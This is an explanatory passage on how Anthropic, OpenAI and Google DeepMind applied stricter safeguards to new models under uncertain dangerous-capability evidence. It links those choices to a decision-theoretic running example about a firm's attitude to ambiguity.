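In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. Anthropic explained that it had not established whether the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so, and its policy allowed it to apply the higher standard without being sure that the model needed it.

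This resembles acting on plausibility. Anthropic had too little evidence to say that the model had crossed the threshold or to rule it out, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason for protection. However, only a dangerous capability was plausible in this sense, and a catastrophe would require much more, including someone who wanted to cause one.

The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests. An early version of the filters, described in an Anthropic research paper from the start of 2025, increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

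OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards that its policy required for systems that could. Google DeepMind dealt with uncertainty by setting an early-warning threshold below the critical level. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, which was presumably less burdensome than treating the model as already dangerous.

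These seemingly cautious decisions don't show that the companies were pessimistic about ambiguity. For the linear firm in the running example, a safeguard that removed all the danger would be worth 110 times the firm's weight on catastrophe. That is 35.2 if the firm uses the plausibility of 0.32 and 3.3 if it uses the belief of 0.03. If the safeguard costs 1, the firm buys it in either case, and so does an ordinary expected-utility firm that thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.01. Cancelling a release would be stronger evidence, because the linear firm gives up its gain of 10 only if its weight on catastrophe is above 0.091.

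Even a cancelled release would not reveal a company's capacity, because the decision also depends on payoffs. A company may add safeguards or delay a model because it fears lawsuits, new regulation or bad publicity, and it may go ahead because a rival is about to. Two companies with the same capacity could therefore make opposite decisions.
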